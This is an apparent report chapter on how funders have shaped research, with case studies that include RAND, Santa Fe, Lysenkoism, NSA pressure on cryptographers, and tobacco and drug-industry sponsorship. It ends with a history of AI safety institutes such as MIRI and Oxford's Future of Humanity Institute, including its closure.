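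Kendrew was also the founding editor of the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1959. Elsewhere in Europe, universities still organised posts around older disciplines, and a young molecular biologist could easily be the only one in their city. In 1964 a group that included Kendrew and Perutz founded the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). Its members elected new members, much as in an academy, but it spent its money on non-members. Its fellowships sent young scientists to laboratories abroad, and its courses taught them techniques that their own departments could not.

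The Volkswagen Foundation, a German charity, paid for much of EMBO's early programme. From the end of the 1960s European governments took over the funding through a separate intergovernmental conference, and in 1974 they founded a shared laboratory with headquarters in Heidelberg. EMBO had started by supporting researchers and contact between them, which cost little, and governments paid for the expensive equipment once there was a community to use it.

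### RAND and its air force patron

The field of nuclear strategy began with a single large customer, the US military. Shortly after the Second World War the US Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company $10 million for a research effort called Project RAND. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation in California, but the new US Air Force remained its main source of income for years. The air force was also RAND's first audience and gave it access to the secret information without which nobody could study nuclear war in detail. The field gained legitimacy partly from mathematicians such as John von Neumann, who encouraged the use of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

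Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, credits RAND and its associates with producing, over about fifteen years, the vocabulary that officials came to use when discussing nuclear weapons. The central idea was second-strike capability, meaning enough surviving weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. A large but vulnerable force may deter nobody, since an enemy who strikes first can destroy it. If both sides can retaliate, neither gains by rushing to attack in a crisis, which strategists call crisis stability.

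In the early 1950s the air force made a routine request for advice on where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, examined which bombers would survive a Soviet attack, rather than which arrangement would be cheapest. He and his colleagues found that aircraft stationed close to the Soviet Union could be destroyed on the ground. They recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling. The team briefed officers repeatedly, and the air force adopted much of the advice.

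The air force had chosen the subject, but RAND's staff had enough freedom to change the question. It probably helped that their answer let the air force keep its bombers and gave it a reason to protect them. The episode is weaker evidence of how RAND would have fared if a study had found the bombers unnecessary.

RAND also gets too much credit. Bernard Brodie wrote his pioneering 1945 essay on the atomic bomb at Yale, before RAND existed, and Herman Kahn had left RAND by the time he published *On Escalation* in 1965. Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* treated military force as a form of bargaining, spent most of his career in universities. At RAND, these people met, argued and gained access to officials. Wallsten, who wants a similar institute for AI governance, accepts that nobody can know whether the concepts would have emerged without RAND.

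Game theory in the 1950s dealt mostly with two players, which suited a contest between two superpowers, but it also encouraged analysts to picture opponents as predictable and rational. Drawing on Alex Abella's history of RAND, Wallsten blames this assumption for serious miscalculations in Vietnam, where American leaders expected gradually heavier bombing to persuade North Vietnam to give way.

In 1964 RAND began interviewing Viet Cong prisoners and defectors for the Defense Department. The first researchers, John Donnell and Joseph Zasloff, described the Viet Cong as disciplined and committed. Leon Gouré then took over the project and reported that air power was damaging the enemy's morale. Some of his colleagues read the interviews differently, but senior officials welcomed his briefings, and his interpretation spread further without anyone having to suppress the less welcome one. When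 an institute's main readers also fund it, few outsiders are in a position to correct its mistakes.

RAND's closeness to government caused other problems. From 1961 several of its leading analysts went to work for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which spread their methods but made it harder to tell advisers from officials. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had copied while he was a RAND analyst. The Defense Department responded by putting the air force in charge of RAND's classified files. RAND remained legally independent, but its patron controlled material that much of its research required.

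Jean-Loup Samaan's study of RAND's later decades, which Wallsten cites, describes a slower decline. Dependence on federal funding, movement of staff in and out of government, and weaker ties to universities wore down the original model. Universities had supplied critics and recruits whom the air force did not choose, so as those ties weakened, RAND became more dependent on its customers even when no customer interfered.

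### A small institute with many members elsewhere

Weaver had described biology as a science of "organized complexity". He explained that a physiologist cannot take out a living heart and study it separately, as a watchmaker can with a spring. In 1984 a group of mostly scientists from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico to study problems of this kind wherever they arose, from immune systems to economies. The chemist George Cowan led the effort, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, gave it prestige.

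The founders had hoped for a large endowment and a graduate school. They had neither, so they started with two workshops in borrowed rooms in the autumn of 1984, where scientists from different disciplines described problems they thought might be related. The institute had no home of its own until 1987, when it rented a former convent. Starting with workshops proved sensible because they tested whether people would come before anybody had paid for a building.

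The Santa Fe Institute's first major research programme was in economics, partly because a bank was willing to pay for it. John Reed, the head of Citicorp, thought conventional economics had served banks badly in the Latin American debt crisis. In 1987 his company paid for a meeting at which about ten economists and ten natural scientists compared methods, and a resident programme in economics followed. Its members began to model markets as crowds of people who learn from experience, whereas standard theory assumed that everyone already knew the best strategy. Citicorp influenced the institute's agenda but did not dictate these models.

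The institute has kept a small resident faculty without tenure and a much larger external faculty who hold jobs elsewhere and visit. Universities pay most of the salaries, which keeps the institute's costs low. Visitors also take the ideas home to their own students and journals, which gives the field an audience. Companies can join a network whose members pay an annual fee and attend meetings but do not direct research. This arrangement gives the budget less protection than it gives individual projects, because companies can still decline to renew.

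Santa Fe has been better at prompting discussion than at defining its field. Critics complained in the 1990s that its researchers had promised general laws of complexity but produced mostly suggestive computer models. Its affiliates depend on physics, biology or economics departments for promotion, so they have reason to publish for those departments first. Few universities have created departments of complexity science, and the subject exists mainly as a set of methods within other disciplines.

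### Does patient funding produce better science?

Perutz's two decades on haemoglobin ended in success, but funders have also been patient with people who found nothing. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known attempt to measure the effect of patient funding, studied American life scientists under two kinds of support. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints investigators for renewable terms, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually awards grants for specified projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure.

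According to Nintil's detailed examination of the study, the researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They used past publications, funding and similar facts to estimate how likely each scientist was to be appointed, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. Then they compared how each group's output changed over time, as Zanardello later did with cities.

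The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that received fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited work before the appointment. Their subjects became more novel, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The researchers concluded that the appointments had encouraged the investigators to explore.

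If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, so the rise in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears. The shift towards new subjects supports the researchers' conclusion better.

The larger difficulty is that HHMI picks people who are already exceptional. Before their appointments, its investigators had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prizewinners, and by the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. The most successful of the 73 investigators had 144 such papers, compared with 38 for the most successful of the 393 prizewinners. Statistical weighting can adjust for recorded differences, but HHMI also interviews its candidates, and its judges may see promise that isn't visible in a publication list. If so, some of the apparent effect of the funding is due to good selection.

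The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of longer support, because HHMI investigators get prestige and freedom along with it. Nintil disputes the study's description of the typical NIH grant as lasting three years, finding that fewer than a tenth were that short. HHMI support, by contrast, lasts a median of 16 years, and investigators who lose it get two more years to wind down. And because HHMI supports only about 250 people, the results don't show that the model would work for ordinary scientists.

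A rival approach is to fund many projects and stop the weak ones early. A mathematical model discussed by Nintil supports this as a way to find breakthroughs, but it assumes that the funder's approach doesn't affect which projects scientists propose. Scientists who expect an early review may not propose slow projects. When the organisers of Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, surveyed recipients, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them.

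Later evidence makes the general argument for tolerance more convincing. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 to see which ones reviewers renewed. They measured risk in four ways, and reviewers renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth on every measure:

| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
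|---|---|---|
| Disrupting earlier work | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Departing from one's own past research | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Standing apart from others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

These are correlations, and public funders may have good reasons to be cautious with risky projects. But when reviewers renewed risky grants, later patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants, which suggests that reviewers were too cautious. Novel work had higher renewal rates overall, so reviewers did not object to novelty itself. They were hardest on risk in novel areas and among inexperienced investigators, and new fields are the most likely to have both.

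## How have governments and companies bent the research they paid for?

Some funders have wanted particular findings or wanted certain subjects left unstudied, unlike the reviewers who turned down risky NIH grants without trying to suppress anything. Soviet officials, the US National Security Agency, cigarette makers and drug companies all steered research, by different means and with very different results. Much depended on whether the researchers could go elsewhere.

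### Soviet genetics and the power of appointment

Soviet geneticists had an international reputation in the 1920s, and their government supported them because it hoped for better crops. Nikolai Vavilov, their leading figure, collected seeds in about fifty countries. In 1929 he became the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

In *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019), Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky describe how this support turned into control. After Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, agriculture fell into crisis and officials demanded quick remedies. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, proposed vernalisation, in which farmers would chill the seeds of winter crops and sow them in spring. He said this would greatly increase yields. In 1929 four experts called the idea promising and advised thorough testing, but in 1931 the authorities ordered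 farms to adopt it anyway. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three. He also believed that chilling changed a plant's heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false.

By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took far too much labour and could do harm, because treated seeds germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin. That year the government removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy, and in 1938 Lysenko got the post. Between 1935 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges. Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent denounced Vavilov to the prime minister in 1939. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute. A former student who had changed sides took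 over Vavilov's plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

Even then, schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko. In October 1947 he asked Stalin for protection. Stalin replied within days that "the future belongs to Michurin". Lysenko had named his doctrine after Michurin, a dead plant breeder.

The agricultural academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Two weeks earlier the government had appointed 35 new full members, bypassing the usual elections, and Stalin had personally reviewed Lysenko's speech. About 700 people attended, and only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four others did so later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused. The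 party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. By one later official's count, several thousand people eventually lost their jobs, rank or leadership positions. The authorities also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in their experiments, and the strains could not be recovered.

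Some scientists protected their work by pretending to agree with Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yielding wheat by genetic methods, but told the session that he had followed Michurin. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, was president of the USSR Academy of Sciences, a separate and more prestigious body. He publicly endorsed Lysenko, but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, the authorities let him handle the purge internally, and his academy lost fewer staff than the universities did.

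Lysenko's predictions kept failing. He had promised Stalin wheat yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when farms commonly got 700 to 800. Stalin knew of the failures by the early 1950s and let a botanical journal criticise Lysenko, but after Stalin died Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Geneticists began setting up laboratories inside physics institutes. Genetics fully returned to teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

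Scientists often rely on repeating a study to expose bad work. Soviet farms had in effect been testing vernalisation since 1931, and it failed. The failure changed little, because the state controlled every job a biologist could hold, and none could safely report it.

### American cryptography: grants, threats and a voluntary censor

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' communications and protects its own government's. Until the 1970s it had little competition in cryptography, the design of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. They had used no classified material, but according to a declassified NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency "regarded the technique as classified".

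The NSA had already tried to control funding for research on codes. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the agency claimed that it alone could fund such research, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much basic research in American universities, was therefore acting illegally. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, but said that the foundation would not accept an objection without reasons.

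That July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present its work. Meyer warned that publishing research on codes could break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal, but added that the university could only defend him in court, not go to jail for him. The lawyer thought a professor could withstand a prosecution better than a student could, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself. The students stood beside him on the stage.

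Other threats were official. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts how George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office responded with a secrecy order, and he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978. That year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. Inman also sought a new law, but by the agency's own account the bill was "dead on arrival".

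In 1980 the NSA intervened in research grants again. It told the NSF that publishing research proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would damage national security, and invited both men to apply to the NSA instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would become secret. The NSF funded him that December, but required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version, and he did not receive his grant until September 1981.

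Rivest had also held an earlier NSF grant, which the NSA had approved. He used it to help develop RSA, the public-key system that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. The NSA's historians complained that his proposal had been so general that "the Agency did not spot the threat". Even expert reviewers with a strong motive to find threats could not tell which proposal would matter. This supports Polanyi's claim that nobody can predict the course of basic research. It also means that a censor would have had to block much harmless work to be safe.

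### What did voluntary review achieve?

At Inman's request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer, to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory censorship and in 1981 recommended a trial in which authors would send papers on codes to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review and that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems.

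Accounts of the results differ. Wallerstein reported that the NSA had objected to two of about 46 submissions by 1982 and had resolved both cases with the authors. Pierce wrote two years later that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still running, with few requests for changes and apparently no long-term chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

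Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions was a respectable number and Pierce's description seems too harsh. The National Research Council's verdict is harder to check, because a list of requested changes cannot include papers that researchers toned down beforehand or projects they avoided. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared the NSA would control his funding and research.

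The NSA had more lasting success out of public view. Inman got the Office of Naval Research, which also funded university research, to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The effect is hard to judge because, as Corrigan-Gibbs points out, funders often don't have to explain rejections. The NSA also influenced the national encryption standard, which companies were reluctant to depart from. It tried to persuade IBM, the designer, to cut the secret key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made trying them all 256 times easier. However, some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened the standard against a form of attack that few outsiders knew about.

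### Cryptographers build their own association

Meanwhile cryptographers were creating an audience that the NSA did not control. In August 1982 David Chaum organised the Crypto '82 conference in Santa Barbara, California, and proposed an international association. *Accounts of IACR Formation*, which includes a report by the historian David Kahn, gives the reasons offered at the time: there were so many conferences that someone needed to coordinate them, and members wanted a bulletin to announce meetings. Nobody in these accounts presents the association as a defence against the government. The NSA was not shut out of the field's meetings either. The programme of the previous year's conference, in CWI's *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, lists a talk by an NSA employee about one of the agency's programmes, in a session partly on funding.

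The association still protected the field. A researcher whose paper displeased the NSA could present it at a meeting run by other cryptographers, and people in several countries would read it. The organisers planned a meeting for March 1983 in Udine, Italy, where American officials had less authority. More than forty years later, the International Association for Cryptologic Research scheduled its 2025 conferences in Madrid, Santa Barbara and Melbourne. The researchers also had advantages that Soviet geneticists lacked in 1948: sympathetic newspapers, universities willing to pay for lawyers, a constitution that protected speech and, increasingly, companies that wanted secure computers.

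The NSA had reason to worry, because foreign governments could have used published methods to hide their messages, and researchers who want credit for a discovery are not neutral judges of its dangers. Hellman later regretted listening to his ego during the dispute. But Inman recalled that demand for strong encryption grew more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was also smaller than he had expected. In hindsight, he said, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could get encryption into use to protect companies and the government. Academics outside the agency could see this need in the 1970s, but the agency missed it.

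### How cigarette makers paid for sound science

By late 1953 experiments and surveys had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research on tobacco and health through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known cancer geneticist and former university president who thought heredity explained much about who got cancer. Outside scientists advised on which applications to fund, and the grantees worked at their own universities.

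Research could help the tobacco companies without Little asking anyone to falsify a result. *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of corporate influence on science, uses smoking to illustrate a strategy of funding research that may be methodologically sound but is "safe" for the sponsor because of its focus. A study of inherited susceptibility to cancer might be correct and useful to other biologists, but it could not show what cigarettes do to the lungs. Besides the findings, the companies gained the scientists' legitimacy, because they could point to respected researchers still searching for causes and say that the matter was unsettled.

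Cigarette makers also interfered with findings. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, the industry spent decades suppressing research that hurt its interests as well as sponsoring research that helped them. Outsiders know how this worked mainly because of lawsuits. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of researchers who took money from the alcohol industry, notes that American cases in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of internal tobacco documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which re-examines an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke, says that only these documents allow researchers to examine how the influence worked. Few other industries have had to release files on that scale, so tobacco may look exceptional partly because its internal documents are public.

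In a more recent case, Philip Morris International's funding agreement with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World required the foundation's research to focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which covers products meant to be less dangerous than cigarettes, and not on broader measures to control tobacco. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that the agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company in 2018, but as "free from improper influence" in 2020.

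Harm reduction is a legitimate subject, because a less dangerous product could save the lives of people who cannot stop smoking. The analysis found that the foundation's output stayed within the agreed field and included all seven types of "safe" research that *The Science for Profit Model* identifies. Any particular study could still be right, but a company that sells both cigarettes and their replacements had decided in advance that the foundation would not study, for example, whether higher taxes would reduce smoking more.

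### Do companies' drug trials favour their drugs?

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether doctors use their products. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) examined the effect of company funding in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

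They reported most results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would.

| Outcome in company-sponsored studies, compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
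| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Lundh and colleagues' estimate for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The researchers found no difference on the other standard checks, such as whether patients were properly assigned to treatments. They concluded that company-funded studies carry a bias that the usual checks miss.

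Companies may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only when they expect success, which could innocently explain some of the favourable results. The reviewers also rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But selecting better drugs doesn't explain why the conclusions of company studies agreed less often with their own results, since an effective drug shouldn't require overstating what the trial found.

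Companies can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A trial may correctly show that a new drug beats a placebo without showing whether it beats the drug doctors already prescribe, and repeating the trial would not fill that gap.

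Newer evidence also links industry funding to favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. The study could not separate the effect of funding from the choice of drug, because companies may fully fund the trials they are most confident about.

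### Which subjects do sponsors avoid?

Lundh's review covered the results of sponsored studies. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018), one of whom also worked on that review, examined how sponsors influence the choice of research questions. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the 36 studies they reviewed. In 19 of these, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tended to favour products and activities they could sell. Medical companies, for example, preferred to study drugs and devices. Food companies preferred to study single nutrients rather than whole diets, which let them advertise a manufactured product containing the nutrient as healthy.

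Seven more studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. They showed that companies chose topics to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits, then promoted those topics through conferences and committees. The last ten studies asked researchers about their experience. According to Corporations and Health's *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect priorities. They disagreed about whether it should, and those who accepted industry money tended to be more comfortable with it.

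Coca-Cola is a well-documented example because it disclosed more than most companies. When members of the same Sydney group examined research funded by food companies, only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail to analyse. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and 10% highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, and each study may have been sound, but together they directed attention towards people's habits and away from sugary drinks. The sample probably understates the problem if companies with more to hide disclosed less.

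Fabbri and colleagues mapped the existing studies but did not estimate the effect's size across science. Some researchers doubt that it is large. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that several studies found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial ties, while others found one. It also explains that the question is hard to settle with surveys because scientists may not notice outside influences on their choice of topic, especially when a whole field shares them.

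Neglected subjects in medicine tend to be ones nobody can profit from. *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects* reports that most studies of Parkinson's disease assess genetic risk without considering environmental exposures. Research on prevention is negligible compared with research on drugs. Commercial pressure is one likely cause, but companies are not solely responsible, because public funders and universities also reward molecular biology.

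### Distorted answers and unasked questions

When funders distort research by choosing which questions get studied, the distortion can last longer than fraud, even if everyone involved is honest. Anyone with the means and freedom to test a false claim about wheat yields or a drug can catch it, but when a question was never asked, there is no claim to test. The omission may be visible only indirectly, through internal documents, rejected applications or a comparison of what different funders chose to support.

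The Soviet case is an exception because a distorted answer survived decades of open failure. Replication protects science only when the people who do it can publish and keep their jobs. The placebo trials fall between the two types because their answers are correct, but the sponsors chose the questions to get those answers.

Directed research is not necessarily bad. Scientists succeeded when governments set out to build an atomic bomb, mass-produce penicillin and develop Covid-19 vaccines. Even Stalin's officials abandoned a planned session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, because they needed nuclear research to succeed. Sponsors also often pick worthwhile questions. Somebody has to find out whether a new drug works, and its maker has good reason to pay. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, guidance for people who review such research, accepts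 that companies fund useful work but warns that their choices of what to fund can depart from public health priorities. Any funder with priorities has to turn some people down, and Weaver could not have changed biology otherwise.

A list of favoured topics is therefore weak evidence of harm. It helps to know whether the funder gives reasons that outsiders can examine. The NSF was right to insist on reasons when the NSA objected to a proposal, because nobody can rebut an unexplained veto. Internal documents are stronger evidence because they can show why a company avoided a topic. It may be setting priorities because others already cover the topic, or it may fear lawsuits and be protecting itself at the public's expense.

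A funder's influence also depends on whether researchers can take a rejected question elsewhere. Adleman could refuse the NSA's money because the NSF could fund him instead. A funder with a narrow mission does little damage when there are many others, but it can close off a subject if it also controls the jobs, the journals or the material to study, as AI companies control their models. Some bodies try to reduce the danger by mixing their sources of money. The Health Effects Institute, for example, studies air pollution with money from both government and carmakers.

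A funder that publishes an unwelcome result, renews the grant and changes its own plans was probably sincere about its priorities. Soviet officials, by contrast, kept promoting vernalisation after it had failed and punished the people who said so. For questions that never received money, the best evidence would be a public record of rejected proposals and the reasons for each rejection, though it would omit the proposals researchers never bothered to write.

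## Where has AI safety research lived outside government?

Most of the first people to study the dangers of advanced AI had no university posts, unlike the American cryptographers whose work the NSA tried to restrict, so they created their own organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager to teach himself, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Transformer traces modern alignment research to his work.

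MIRI was independent of any university, so no department could veto its research or lend it credibility. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. MIRI's Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, and also wrote a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent researchers credit these writings with drawing them into the field.

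### A three-year project at Oxford

AI safety research first gained academic standing through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had given the university more than £70 million, its largest gift at the time. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. One of those colleagues, Sandberg, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The report explains that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these.

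At first FHI often had to study what its funders wanted. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were at risk because they all relied on the same catastrophe models. Outside faculty members sat on FHI's appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire.

AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or destroy its long-term potential, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Bostrom also wrote a paper with Yudkowsky, which Ough treats in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academia. AI practitioners doubted that the subject contained any real science, so FHI's researchers began publishing at ordinary AI conferences.

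The book's success brought in more money. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received, and it left FHI free to choose its own questions. FHI grew to about 40 staff. Most had contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% received an extension. Sandberg defends the short contracts as the only way to take chances on unusual people, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

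### How the institute closed

In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy remained unspent because the faculty controlled appointments.

FHI's staff had complained about Oxford's procedures for years. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and the staff jokingly called that amount of work "the Oxford". During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project, was offered money to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

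In 2021 FHI's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI also persuaded Open Philanthropy to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was poorly received.

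In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

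To save the institute, FHI's senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of the plans worked, partly because the staff valued Oxford's name. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 an IT worker told Lewis Hammond, a researcher, that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

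### Who was to blame?

Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Its public statement praised FHI's contribution but gave no specific reason for the closure, and its reply to Ough's detailed questions was similar. Almost everything known about the dispute therefore comes from FHI's side.

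Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were meant to stifle their work. Some also thought FHI had brought trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford.

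FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggested that FHI had outgrown its place at Oxford. Another had heard that the university disliked FHI's hiring of many junior people, though a third replied that this was only a small part of the story. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

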